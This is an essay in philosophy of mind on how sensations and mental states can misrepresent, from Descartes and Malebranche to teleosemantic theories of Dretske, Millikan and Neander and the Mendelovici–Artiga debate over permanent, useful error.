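The pain in the missing foot and the thirst in dropsy are false only because conditions are abnormal. Healthy people in normal conditions make a different mistake when they judge that a fire contains something like the warmth they feel. Descartes blames this on habit. He gives the same explanation for the belief that a star is no bigger than a small torch. The star affects the eye no more than the torch does, but nature does not push us to that conclusion, and he says he reached it in childhood without any reason. Patterson notes that by the Third Meditation he attributes even the belief that external things send us likenesses of themselves to a "blind impulse" rather than reliable judgement. We lose nothing by giving up the judgement about fire, since someone who no longer makes it will still pull her hand away.

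In the Third Meditation, Descartes also says that only judgements can be false in the strict sense, but that an idea is "materially" false if it represents what is nothing as if it were something. For example, if cold is only the absence of heat, an idea that presents cold as a real quality is materially false even if no one makes a judgement. Descartes finds his ideas of heat and cold so unclear that he can't tell from them whether cold is the absence of heat, heat is the absence of cold, both are real qualities, or neither is.

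The theologian Antoine Arnauld thought this was confused. He argued that the idea of cold is just cold itself as it is present to the mind, and he asked Descartes what the supposedly false idea represents. If cold is an absence and the idea represents an absence, the idea is true. If the idea represents something real, it is not the idea of cold. It may be a true idea of something else, and the only mistake is to judge that it is an idea of cold. Any account of misrepresentation faces a version of this question, because it has to explain what makes a state about the thing it gets wrong.

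Descartes replied that by "materially false" he meant that the idea gives us material for a false judgement. It is so obscure that he can't tell whether it presents something real outside him, and he is therefore tempted to judge that it does. He added that ideas of imaginary gods tempt us little to make false judgements, ideas of colour and cold tempt us more, and bodily appetites, such as thirst in dropsy, tempt us most.

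This is a weaker claim than the original one. A blurred photograph can lead someone to a false conclusion without depicting anything falsely, and on this part of the reply a sensation of cold may mislead in the same way. But Descartes also says that we often refer confused ideas to something other than what they are ideas of, and that the idea of cold may really be a sensation with no existence outside the mind. That suggests an error about what the idea is of, not just a lack of clarity. The two remarks support different interpretations, and each has modern defenders.

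### Whether a sensation's purpose fixes its content

Some readers think that, for Descartes, sensations do not represent anything. They can cite the *Principles*, where he says that tastes, smells, colours and the like "do not represent anything outside our thought". De Rosa (2007), in *A teleological account of Cartesian sensations*, reports the usual reply, that a sensation can represent a thing without resembling it. Descartes's own comparison of sensations with words supports this reply.

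Many scholars hold instead that a sensation represents whatever normally causes it. On this causal account, a sensation of heat and a physicist's idea of heat both represent moving particles, the sensation obscurely and the idea clearly. According to De Rosa, Alison Simmons argued in *Are Cartesian Sensations Representational?* (1999) that this account makes the senses a redundant and inferior copy of the intellect. Simmons also objected that it makes ordinary sensations false, which is hard to reconcile with an honest God, and that it does not explain why a pain in the foot represents the injury rather than the motions in the nerve and brain that also cause the pain.

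Simmons thinks the purpose of sensations solves these problems. Descartes says that the brain motion could have represented something else to the mind, and that God chose the pain in the foot because it best preserves the body. She infers that this purpose explains both why the pain represents the injury rather than the brain motion and why the injury appears to the mind as a pain rather than as a tear in some fibres. On her view, sensations represent what she calls "ecological" properties, which concern how things bear on our welfare. Pain represents bodily damage, tickling represents bodily health, and colours represent differences between surfaces. The senses therefore represent different things from the intellect, rather than the same things less accurately. When someone sees a banana as yellow, her sensation is correct if the banana is ripe and incorrect if it is not, although nothing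 on the surface of either banana resembles the yellow she sees.

Simmons adds that if God gave an angel the sensation of a pain in the foot, the sensation might seem to the angel to be about harm to a foot. But it would not represent anything bodily, because it would not belong to a system that begins with damage to a body and ends with protecting it.

De Rosa doubts that damage and health can be properties of bodies that have only size, shape and motion. Colour is a further difficulty, because a difference between two surfaces has no obvious connection with anyone's welfare. Simmons later conceded, in a 2008 passage quoted in *Cartesian Imperativism* (Gottlieb and Parvizian 2017), that properties like bodily damage have no place in Descartes's physical world. She then proposed that the mind projects the pleasantness or unpleasantness of its own sensations onto bodies.

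De Rosa also argues that sensations can have a purpose without getting their content from it. A gardener may hang up a thermometer to protect her seedlings, but it indicates the temperature because the liquid in it expands with heat. Similarly, sensations may help keep us alive because they already carry information about bodies. Descartes's order of argument fits this reading. He first infers from our varied sensations that bodies vary, and only then infers that bodies can help or harm us, since some sensations are pleasant and others are not.

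De Rosa's charge of circularity is less convincing. She says that we can't specify when a sensation is beneficial unless we already know what it represents. But we can know that resting an injured foot is beneficial without any view about what pain represents.

The most important objection for useful falsehoods is that a representation can serve its purpose without being true. De Rosa imagines a mind that needs false beliefs to survive because the truth is too awful to bear. If the purpose is survival, such a mind is working well, so a biological purpose can't guarantee that sensations are true. Simmons could answer that a sensation's truth consists in doing its job. De Rosa replies that Descartes instead thought a true idea is one that corresponds to how things are.

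Simmons and De Rosa also disagree about the amputee who feels pain in a missing limb. De Rosa argues that if Simmons is right, a sensation should be false only when the system malfunctions, yet the amputee is deceived even though his nerves and brain work just as God designed them. A defender of Simmons can answer that the system is still failing the union of mind and body. De Rosa rejects this because she thinks Descartes regarded talk of such failures as a label that we impose, as we do when we call a clock faulty. Simmons had argued in 2001 that Descartes says this only of the body taken by itself. The text favours Simmons here, since Descartes explicitly contrasts a mere label with the genuine error of a mind joined to a body with dropsy. This shows that sensations really have a purpose, but it leaves open whether the purpose determines what they represent.

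On De Rosa's own account, a sensation is causally connected to something real, and the intellect then works out what that thing is. So the sensation of heat is about moving particles, but presents them as if they resembled the feeling. According to a review of her later book, *Descartes and the Puzzle of Sensory Representation*, her developed view is that a sensation represents an object by describing it.

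Gottlieb and Parvizian accept that Simmons's original account might explain how pain protects us, but object that it gives bodies properties that Descartes's physics doesn't allow. They think De Rosa's account fits the physics but doesn't explain why pain makes us act, since learning the size and shape of a disturbance in your ankle wouldn't give you much reason to sit down. They propose that pain, hunger and thirst have the content of commands, such as an order to take the weight off that ankle. A command can't be false, even when it goes unfulfilled. They call the proposal somewhat speculative and limit it to these three sensations. Some of Descartes's wording counts against it. He says that when the throat is dry, nothing is more useful to know than that we need a drink, and the claim that we need a drink can be true or false. He also says that the senses deceive us when a pain felt in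 the foot comes from somewhere else. Gottlieb and Parvizian can accommodate both remarks, since they allow that a pain might also have descriptive content, but that content can still be false.

### Malebranche on preservation without truth

The French priest and philosopher Nicolas Malebranche adopted much of Descartes's account and made it more extreme. In *The Search after Truth* (1674–75), he holds that God gave us senses only to preserve our bodies, and that they are reliable guides to staying alive but not to the truth. He applies this even to visible size, shape and motion, the properties that bodies really have in Descartes's physics. He argues that our eyes show us how large things are relative to our bodies, not how large they are in themselves.

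Malebranche also denies that sensations represent anything. In his view, they are modifications of the soul, and we know bodies through ideas that exist in God. Simmons, in *Sensation in a Malebranchean mind*, calls this theory of mind "rather weird" from a modern point of view. De Rosa notes that Malebranche read Descartes as also denying that sensations represent.

Malebranche uses a burnt hand to explain why preserving the body might require something other than truth. If the soul perceived only what happens in the hand, he says, it would perceive fibres moving and separating, and would hardly care. We pull the hand away because we feel a pain that seems to be in it. He thinks sensations come with "natural judgements" that place pain in the hand and colour on the surfaces of objects. In his view, these judgements are false, since pain and colour belong to the soul. But God makes them in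 us to protect us, and we can't stop them even when we know they are false.

### Which readings make normal sensations false

Under Mendelovici's strict definition, a state reliably misrepresents only if it is wrong every time. Pain in a missing foot does not meet this definition, because the same pain is usually right about the foot. The important case is the warmth a healthy person feels beside a real fire.

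On De Rosa's reading, that sensation meets the definition of a useful but false representation. It presents moving particles as something like the feeling of warmth, which no particles are, and this error recurs at every fire. The sensation is useful because it tracks the particles' motion. On Simmons's original reading, the warmth is correct if it represents how the fire bears on the body's welfare, and the senses err only when something interferes, as in dropsy. If sensations represent nothing, the warmth can't be false, though it can still track the fire and prompt a person to move. On Gottlieb and Parvizian's reading, pain, hunger and thirst are commands and so can't be false, but this doesn't change whether colour sensations can be.

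If only judgements can be false, as Descartes says in part of his reply to Arnauld, the permanent error is the belief that the fire contains something like the warmth we feel. That belief is always false, but it is not useful, because the sensation protects us whether or not we hold the belief. Malebranche's natural judgements are also always false, and everyone makes them, but he thinks we would look after our bodies less well without them. The example of the burnt hand, however, shows only that a bare perception of moving fibres would not make us act. A sensation that truthfully represented damage, and also hurt, might protect the hand equally well. On Simmons's original account, pain is such a sensation. That account depends on a sensation's purpose being able to settle what it represents, which Descartes never states as a general principle.

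## How theories based on biological function explain error

Since the 1980s, philosophers have turned that principle into a family of theories called teleosemantics, which replace God with natural selection and learning. On these theories, what a state represents depends on its function, or on the functions of the systems that produce and use it. Their main attraction is that they explain how a state can be wrong, which is hard to do without mentioning purposes.

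### The disjunction problem

Suppose a certain state occurs in a farmer's brain when she sees a horse, and one night a cow in a dark field causes the same state. She seems to have mistaken the cow for a horse. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "horse or cow at night", so it is true of the cow in the field. The same would apply to anything else that caused the state, so she could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement whose parts are joined by "or".

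Requiring a stricter link between a state and its cause doesn't explain error. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* raises this problem for Dretske's early theory, which says that a state indicates whatever is certain to be present when the state occurs. Suppose one in a hundred of the farmer's horse states is caused by a cow at night. The probability that a horse is present, given the state, is then only 0.99, so the state doesn't indicate a horse. The probability that either a horse or a cow at night is present is 1, so the theory gives the state that broader content, which makes error impossible.

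We could instead say that a state represents only what causes it in good conditions, such as daylight. We would then have to define good conditions without relying on whether the state is right in them.

### Why functions allow failure

A heart that stops pumping still has the function of pumping blood. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why with a definition from the philosopher Karen Neander. Roughly, an organ's function is what earlier organs of that type did that helped the animal's ancestors to reproduce, and that caused natural selection to favour the genes for it. Because functions depend on this history, an organ can have a function that it is unable to perform. If the farmer's state similarly has the function of occurring when there is a horse, then the cow has made it misfire, and its meaning does not include "cow at night".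 Learning can supply such functions too, since it also keeps some states and responses because of their past effects.

Selection usually favours a trait for a chain of effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes helps them take up more oxygen. They can then live on higher ground and reach richer pasture, which makes them healthier and more likely to breed. The frog, the standard example, has a similar chain. Its visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, which helps it catch them, get food and survive. Every link helps to explain why frogs have this detector, so function alone does not settle which link the frog represents. The main versions of teleosemantics differ in which link they treat as the one represented.

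### Dretske and the magnetic bacteria

Dretske used "indicate" in a sense that means a state cannot indicate something false. To explain how error is possible, he proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A state can fail to perform its function, and when it does, it can misrepresent.

Dretske's test case was a marine bacterium that needs to avoid oxygen. It contains tiny magnets called magnetosomes that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so direct it down towards sediment, where there is little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead the bacteria upwards to their deaths. Dretske realised that his proposal did not show that this apparent mistake was a real one. If the function of the magnetosomes is to indicate oxygen-free water, they have failed. But they indicate oxygen-free water only by indicating the direction of the local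 magnetic field, so selection favoured them for indicating both. If their function is to indicate the field, they have worked correctly, because the bar magnet really does change the local field and the magnetosomes line up with it.

The disjunction problem would remain even if the bacteria had a second sense. If they could also find deep water by its darkness, their state could have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske's answer was to require learning. If a creature can always learn new signs of the same thing, there is no fixed list of signs for its state to represent, so the state must represent the thing itself. On this view, bacteria don't make mistakes because they can't learn new signs. But the requirement also implies that no creature can make mistakes with an inborn sense, which is hard to accept, and Dretske later seems to have dropped the requirement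 as a general rule.

Dretske kept learning at the centre of his 1988 theory, which *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) sets out and tries to improve. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when it hears a tone, because pressing then brings food. When the tone sounds after training, it causes a brain state that triggers the press. The state controls the press only because it indicated the tone during training. Dretske calls this past indication a *structuring cause*, because it explains why the animal's brain is wired as it is. On his theory, a state represents something if learning gave the state control over behaviour because it indicated that thing.

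Buckner argues that this theory can explain error or assign definite contents, but has trouble doing both. If indication requires a perfect correlation during training, the state has a definite content, but it can be wrong only after training, in a new environment. But real learners make mistakes throughout training, and experts keep improving for decades. If a looser correlation is enough, mistakes during training are possible, but too many contents qualify. A state that makes a bird peck might indicate a housefly, a fly, prey or a small dark speck, each to some degree, and each of these also correlates to some degree with getting food.

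His solution is that a state represents whatever the animal's learning tends to make it a better sign of, as the animal corrects itself after failed predictions. Suppose the bird pecks at windblown grit, expecting food, and gets none. If failures like this gradually make the state a better sign of prey and a worse sign of specks in general, then the state represents prey, and it was wrong about the grit. The bird's own response to failure is the evidence of the error.

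This account suits animals that learn flexibly, and Buckner does not apply it to every representation. For animals that learn as little as frogs do, he thinks more modest contents, closer to how things look, are most plausible. A permanent and useful error might also never lead to a failed prediction, and it is unclear how it would then count as an error on this account.

### Millikan and the needs of the consumer

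Ruth Millikan's theory, first published in full in 1984, puts more weight on how a system uses a representation. She treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, and holds that selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the nearby beavers that dive in response are the consumers.

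Millikan works out what a beaver's splash means from the past occasions when diving in response to a splash helped the ancestors of today's beavers, and so helped to preserve the habit. On her account, for diving to help in its usual way, there had to be danger near the place of the splash at the time it was made. A splash somewhere else means danger there, so a single rule covers all the splashes. The rule for the honeybee's waggle dance is more detailed, because the direction and length of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar.

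A lucky success does not change what a signal represents. If a beaver dives in response to a tail splash that was a false alarm, and happens to escape a falling branch, the splash still did not correspond to the kind of danger that explains why beavers dive.

Snapping helped frogs when it brought in food, so the state that triggers snapping means that there is frog food at a certain place now. When a lead pellet triggers it, the state is false. This account also gives a reason to ignore the intermediate causes that troubled Dretske, such as the light from a fly and the image on the retina, because neither of these provides food.

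It is difficult to say which of the conditions that made snapping useful belong in the content of the frog's state. Snapping also needed gravity and oxygen to do any good, but the state doesn't seem to be about those. One reply is that gravity and oxygen are present whether or not the state occurs, so they have no special connection to it. It is harder to exclude the conditions that the fly is uninfected and that no crow is nearby, because eating an infected fly, or a healthy one with a crow standing nearby, might do a frog more harm than good. Neander therefore objected that, on Millikan's theory, the state should mean something like "uninfected food with no crow about".

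Millikan answered that the frog's visual system picks up no natural signs of infection or crows, so it can't have the function of reporting on them. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, finds this unconvincing, because Millikan requires only a correlation between the sign and what it signifies. Small moving things did correlate with safe food on the occasions that shaped the frog's detector. Requiring that a property itself affect what the frog's eye does would exclude infection, but it would also exclude nutrition, because a frog cannot see whether something is nutritious.

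Millikan described what the frog represents as "an edible bug" in 1990 and as "frog food" in 1991. Martínez has argued that Millikan's theory probably implies an even more general content, "something good for frogs". Millikan returned to the example in a 2024 paper called *Teleosemantics and the Frogs*.

### Neander and the causes of the state

Neander's theory starts instead with the system that produces the representation. A sensory system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, where responding to something means being changed by it. Each state represents what the system has the function of responding to by going into that state. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrition, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to nutrition. The state therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there.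 Such things were usually food, which explains why the detector evolved but is not part of the content.

On Neander's account, the frog's visual system represents an object, such as a fly, rather than the light that reaches the eye, although the light might seem the better candidate. The system responds to both, but it responds to the light in order to respond to the object.

If a frog's visual system represents only that something is small, dark and moving, then a pellet with those features does not deceive the frog. The frog can still make other errors. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand and even their own legs, which are not small, dark, moving things of the right kind. Seeing a grey patch as red because of the colours around it would be a similar error in people.

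Neander meant her theory only for the senses. Thoughts about tomorrow would otherwise be a counterexample, because tomorrow does not cause them. The theory might be too strict even for vision, because we judge distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it. Critics have argued that the theory therefore implies that we cannot see how far away things are when we rely on such cues.

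### Which of these animals is wrong

The frog snaps at a fly, a diseased fly, a pellet or a scrap of meat on a thread, as long as the object is small and dark enough and moves in the right way. Whether it has made a mistake depends on what we take its internal state to represent.

| If the state means | Healthy fly | Infected fly | Scrap of meat | Lead pellet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving thing | true | true | true | true |
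| Prey animal | true | true | false | false |
| Frog food | true | true | true | false |
| Something good for frogs | true | false | true | false |

The theories disagree about bacteria and beetles in the same way. Following their internal magnets helped earlier bacteria only when it led them away from oxygen. So on Millikan's theory, a bacterium near a bar magnet wrongly represents oxygen-free water as lying in the direction its magnets point. On Neander's theory, if it applies to organisms this simple, the magnets represent the direction of the local magnetic field, and do so accurately even when following them kills the bacterium.

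Earlier jewel beetles benefited from trying to mate only when the object was a female, so on Millikan's theory a male that tries to mate with a beer bottle misrepresents it as a female. Neander's theory supports Cohen's suggestion that the male correctly represents a shiny brown surface. Dretske's original proposal does not settle what the beetle or the bacterium represents, because the beetle detects females by detecting shiny brown surfaces, just as the bacterium detects deep water by detecting a magnetic field. The beetle is therefore evidence that evolution favours fitness over truth only if we have already rejected interpretations like Cohen's.

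Neander's objection that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific also applies to mating. She pointed out that only matings with fertile females that lived long enough to reproduce explain why male hoverflies can detect mates. On Millikan's theory, the detector would then mean "fertile female that will not be eaten soon". By the same reasoning, a male jewel beetle would be wrong about an infertile female as well as a bottle.

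Intuitions about frogs are a poor way to choose between these contents. *How Frogs See the World* proposes a better test, which is whether the contents a theory assigns fit the best scientific explanations of what animals do. Neander thought this test favoured her theory over Millikan's. Mainstream theories of vision hold that the brain represents an object's surface features before anything deeper that matters for survival, whereas on Millikan's theory the frog represents food directly.

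Withrington applies the test to studies of animal behaviour and gets a different answer. Jörg-Peter Ewert, whose experiments on toads philosophers often cite, describes a toad as treating an artificial stimulus "as a prey animal". On this reading, toads and frogs use small moving shapes to recognise prey, rather than recognising the shapes themselves. Withrington therefore combines the two approaches, holding that a state represents something that both normally causes it and makes the resulting behaviour worthwhile. His *Frogs recognize prey* (2024) applies this to perception. Prey animals meet both conditions, but nutrition does not normally cause the state.

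However, a fly causes the frog's state by being small, dark and moving, and the pellet shows that those features are enough without the fly. So Withrington needs a reason to name the fly, rather than its features, as the cause. His reason is that biologists explain the snapping by saying that the frog recognises prey, but they may say this mainly because it is convenient. He also allows that researchers studying how the visual system processes an image may need contents closer to Neander's, in which case he and Neander could both be right about different stages of the same process.

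Others doubt that the frog's state has a single correct content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that no solution so far is convincing, but then defends one. Bergman argues that we can accept the indeterminacy in the frog because we have good reasons to think it does not extend to human beliefs. If the frog's content is indeterminate, there may be no fact about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong, even though it gets no food.

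### Alarms that are usually false

A trait can have a function that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though hardly any of them do. Similarly, on Millikan's theory, a beaver's tail splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, because past splashes only had to correspond to danger often enough to make diving worthwhile for the beavers that heard them.

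How often depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as it did for the oversensitive predator alarm. Martínez credits the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith with making a similar point in 1991. Suppose that beavers in a pond hear a thousand rustles in a season, and that wolves make ten of them. With the same invented numbers as before, a beaver loses 1 unit by diving, which always saves it from a wolf, and 100 units by failing to dive when there is a wolf. Four ways of sounding the alarm compare as follows.

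| Policy | Splashes | True splashes | Wolves missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never splash | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Splash only at clear signs of a wolf | 10 | 6 | 4 | 410 |
| Splash at any suspicious rustle | 200 | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Splash at 200 rustles chosen at random | 200 | 2 | 8 | 1,000 |

The careful beaver's warning splashes are true six times in ten, and the nervous beaver's only once in twenty. But the nervous beaver's colony loses half as much, so selection would favour the nervous beaver.

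But some of the splashes must be true. The random beaver splashes as often as the nervous one, and exactly one in a hundred of its splashes is true. At that rate, the benefits of splashing in this example only equal the harms, so splashing is no better than silence. It would be worse if wolves never came when the beaver splashed. On Millikan's theory, the splash also gets its meaning from the occasions when there was a wolf, which is why the nervous beaver's other 190 splashes count as errors.

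The share of true alarms again depends on what the alarm is taken to mean. Vervet monkeys have one call for leopards and similar predators, another for eagles and a third for snakes, and they escape differently in response to each. A young vervet that gives the eagle call at a harmless bird is clearly mistaken, and such mistakes become rarer with age. Withrington points out that running up a tree brings no benefit when the leopard has just eaten, so on Millikan's theory the leopard call should mean "hungry leopard", or at least a leopard with cubs to feed. Many calls that biologists regard as correct would then be false, even though the monkeys and their calls were the same.

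A signal can also keep its meaning after it has stopped ever being true. If hunters killed all the wolves around the pond, and nothing else there threatened beavers, every later splash would be false, because it would still mean danger. Its function comes from the past. How long the splash would keep this meaning depends on the account of function. Some philosophers hold that only recent selection counts, which is why an emu's wings no longer have the function of flight. On their view, a splash that never again coincided with danger would eventually lose its function, and could then no longer be false. A state that was useful but false from the beginning is harder for teleosemantics to explain, because it has no true occasions in its past.

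Standard versions of teleosemantics have the odd consequence that a creature with no history of selection has no beliefs or perceptions and can't be right or wrong about anything. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined such a creature, Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself produced by a chance collision of particles. Swampman would talk and act just like Davidson, but none of its parts would have a history of selection. Some defenders of teleosemantics accept this consequence and say that we are misled by how much Swampman looks like a product of evolution. Others give up the historical account. Bence Nanay, for example, ties a trait's function to what *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so a creature with no past could still make mistakes.

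### The kimu

Paul Pietroski published a thought experiment in 1992 in which selection seems to give a state the wrong content. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that enters a state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because the kimu on the hill escape the snorf.

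Pietroski thinks B obviously represents red. On Millikan's theory, B instead means that there are no snorf in that direction, since climbing helped the ancestors of today's kimu by taking them away from snorf, not by taking them to something red. Yet today's kimu may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of them. If someone planted a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join the crowd. Pietroski concludes that all the evidence from their behaviour would count against the claim that they represent snorf.

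The kimu apparently could not learn from seeing the snorf that they had made a mistake, and this counts against Millikan's reading. They respond to red, and information about predators would not change that. Their walk to the flag does not rule out her reading by itself, because an animal that misrepresents a place as safe will also walk into danger.

Millikan accepts the result. She holds that B means something like "fewer snorf this way", and that the properties a state represents need not be the ones that cause it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not think that there is food in a certain direction, since no animal can see that something is nutritious. Carolyn Price also defends this reading, arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. But people climb hills for the view, and wanting to see something red seems reason enough. It is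 also doubtful that a theory of content for simple animals should aim to make their behaviour look sensible.

On Neander's theory, B means red, as Pietroski thinks it should, because the kimu's visual system responds to red and not to the absence of snorfs. A kimu that follows the flag to its death has therefore perceived the flag correctly. So the kimu are a problem for theories that derive content from benefits, but not for teleosemantics as a whole.

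*What Really Lives in the Swamp* objects that it is unclear what philosophers of science should learn from invented creatures like the kimu. Withrington offers a real case with the same structure. Spix's disc-winged bats roost inside rolled-up leaves, and a bat that has found a suitable leaf calls from inside it to guide its group there. One benefit of roosting in the leaf is protection from predators, so on a theory like Millikan's, the call should mean, at least in part, that the place is safe. But the biologists who study the bats say the call conveys the location of the roost.

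When a snake is waiting beside the leaf, the call is false if it means "safe place here" but true if it means "roost here", even though the bats that follow it are in danger. Withrington prefers the "roost here" reading because it matches what prompts a bat to call and where the others go when they hear it.

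## Whether such theories can allow error that is permanent and useful

On Millikan's theory, a beaver's warning splash can be false because earlier splashes were true. If nothing has ever been coloured, colour experience would never have been true, but it would still be useful. Mendelovici argues that teleosemantics leaves almost no room for this kind of error, and that other *tracking theories* have the same fault. These theories hold that a state represents whatever causes it, or correlates with it, under certain favoured conditions.

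A theory can solve the disjunction problem by explaining occasional mistakes and still be unable to allow for the kind Mendelovici describes, which happens every time.

### The argument

Tracking theories need favoured conditions because one state can track many things. A migrating bird might have a state that tracks both Florida and magnetic south, and a theory has to pick out the one that the state represents. Mendelovici's argument is about the conditions that theories use to do this:

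1. A state can't be false in the conditions that fix its content, because it represents whatever it tracks there.
2. In those conditions, the state is successful in some way other than being true. It helps its owner, or does what it did for the owner's ancestors, or has a strong causal link to something.
3. A state that is wrong every time can be successful in all these ways.
4. So a tracking theory can count such a state as wrong only in contrived cases.
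5. A theory of what representation is should leave room for such states.

Mendelovici supports the third step with the examples of the car park and the bitter food, where a consistent error works as well as the truth. Most errors come with some other fault, such as the fever of a man who hallucinates or the poor light in which a farmer mistakes a cow for a horse. A theory can therefore ignore those occasions when it determines a representation's content. If colour experience is always false, it has no other fault that would let a theory ignore it.

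### Current benefits and causal laws

On the simplest tracking theory, a state represents what it corresponds to when it is helping its owner survive or flourish. The philosopher Michael Tye has held a similar view. Suppose that nothing is red and that experiences of red track a type of reflectance. When such an experience helps a driver find her car, the theory implies that it represents that reflectance, and so is true. A defender of the theory could count colour experience as always false only by saying that it never helps anyone, which isn't credible.

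Jerry Fodor's theory explains representation through causal laws, without reference to benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with dogs and foxes. A distant fox can cause the state that means "dog", but only because dogs cause that state and people mistake foxes for dogs. If dogs stopped causing the state, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause it if foxes stopped. Fodor calls this relation *asymmetric dependence*, and on his theory a state represents the cause on which its other causes depend.

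An experience would represent redness only if its link to reflectances depended on a link to redness. But if nothing is red, redness causes no experiences, and reflectances cause them anyway. Fodor could answer that laws can involve things that don't exist. It might be a law that unicorn horn makes poisoned water safe to drink, and there might similarly be a law linking redness to our experiences even though nothing is red.

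Mendelovici replies that the link between reflectances and colour experiences is at least as strong as the link between horses and thoughts of horses. The unused law would have to be even more basic, and the only reason to believe in it is that the theory needs it. She also doubts that a visual system that evolved to respond to reflectances would respond to simple colours if they existed.

### A world that used to be coloured

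Teleosemantics has a better answer because it holds that a state's content depends on its history, and the world may have changed since then. Mendelovici imagines that our ancestors lived among coloured things. Having experiences of red when they saw red things helped them survive, so those experiences represented redness. Then the world lost its colours. We inherited the same experiences, which are still useful because they now track reflectances, but they all are false because they still represent redness.

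This error would not last. Our experiences now help us by tracking reflectances, so natural selection is keeping them for this new reason, and our descendants' experiences will represent reflectances.

| | What the experience usefully tracked in earlier generations | What it tracks now | What it represents | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestors | redness | redness | redness | true |
| Us | redness | a reflectance | redness | false |
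| Descendants | a reflectance | a reflectance | a reflectance | true |

Mendelovici calls such cases unstable. She contrasts them with "clean" cases of reliable misrepresentation, which are useful, persist over generations, and involve a strong causal connection, as we would expect of a consistent error. According to teleosemantics, the error's usefulness eventually makes the state true.

The instability arises only if recent selection replaces older selection in fixing content. If the original selection fixed the content for good, our descendants would be wrong too. But this version would still require that things were once coloured, and colour eliminativists generally think that nothing ever was. Dretske's theory of learning has a similar problem within a single lifetime, since red things would have to be present while the animal was learning.

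An anonymous reviewer suggested to Mendelovici that a false state might stay useful by luck. In Millikan's example of lucky success, a chameleon matches its background so badly that a passer-by takes pity on it and moves it to a surface it does match. Mendelovici answers that such success could not happen regularly and still be luck. If people regularly rescued conspicuous chameleons, selection would begin to favour being conspicuous, and rescue would become the normal way for the colour change to protect the animal.

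### Artiga's defence of teleosemantics

Artiga, in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (2013), replies that the theory can handle most cases of reliable misrepresentation. His first example is the cockroach, whose fine rear hairs detect fast-moving air and trigger an escape. Like the jumpy creature's alarms, the hairs' signals are probably false most of the time but not always, so they don't meet Mendelovici's strict definition.

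Artiga also offers two cases meant to satisfy the strict definition. One is the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle surrounded by large circles looks smaller than an equal circle surrounded by small ones. Mendelovici doubts that this qualifies, because the same state that misrepresents this circle's size correctly represents other circles that really are that size.

The other case is a toad that grows up in a laboratory where the only small moving things are nutritious pellets. Artiga says it will be wrong all its life, and that if flies died out, every toad would be wrong about flies. Selection might take centuries to change what the toad's state represents. This example works only if that state means something like "fly", because if it means "food", the toad is right about the pellets.

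If the toad's state does mean "fly", Artiga has shown that an "unstable" error can outlast any individual. But the state was true of the flies that earlier toads ate. He accepts that teleosemantics cannot allow a state to represent one property when a different property explains why selection favoured it. He and Mendelovici therefore agree that the theory rules out such cases, but disagree about whether this is a fault.

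Artiga thinks it isn't a problem that the theory rules out permanent, useful error, because saying that it does is "just a different way of stating the theory". Any theory that gives sufficient conditions for something rules out cases that meet the conditions but lack the thing. Mendelovici answers that a consequence can be unacceptable even if it follows directly from the theory.

She is right about that, but Artiga's point still matters. To describe a clean case, we have to say that a state represents redness even though it has only ever tracked reflectances. A defender of teleosemantics will deny that the state represents redness, so the case counts against the theory only if we have independent evidence of what the state represents.

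### Why a theory should leave room for permanent error

One of Mendelovici's two main reasons is that permanent error might explain a mixture of success and failure. A person can find a dictionary in a dark room by its weight, but might wrongly infer that it would be just as hard to lift on the Moon. Perhaps her experience represents heaviness as a property of the book alone, but actually tracks a relation between the book and the Earth. The experience would then be reliable enough for finding the book, but its false content would lead to her mistake about the Moon.

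Artiga replies that teleosemantics already allows some reliable misrepresentation, so it can use explanations of this kind. Mendelovici answers that it can use them only while the error is unstable, although the example does not require the error to be unstable. A simpler possible explanation is that the experience correctly represents how hard the book is to lift here, but the person falsely believes it would be just as hard to lift anywhere. Mendelovici accepts that other explanations are possible, so the example shows only that permanent error would be a useful option.

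Her other reason is that tracking theories make it too easy to prove that colours exist. Someone could notice that her experiences of redness are useful to her in the way they were to her ancestors. A tracking theory implies that whatever she represents in such conditions exists, so she could conclude that redness exists without examining any tomatoes. Mendelovici compares this with finding out whether Bigfoot exists, which we do by looking for the animal or its footprints, not by asking whether our thoughts about it are useful.

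Artiga accepts the inference but says it shows only that the property existed at some time in the past. He argues that scientists reason the same way. Critics of the idea that people have an inborn fear of spiders object that only 0.1 per cent of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous. He takes them to assume that an inborn fear would require enough poisonous spiders in the past. Philosophers have also argued that the concept of a carburettor can't be inborn, and he takes their reason to be that our ancestors had no carburettors.

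Mendelovici replies that these arguments are about usefulness, and the passages she quotes support her reading. In them, Kim Sterelny and Jesse Prinz, the philosophers Artiga cites, say that such concepts would have given our ancestors no advantage. A concept could be useless even if its object was common, and it could also be useful if its object did not exist, which is the possibility in dispute.

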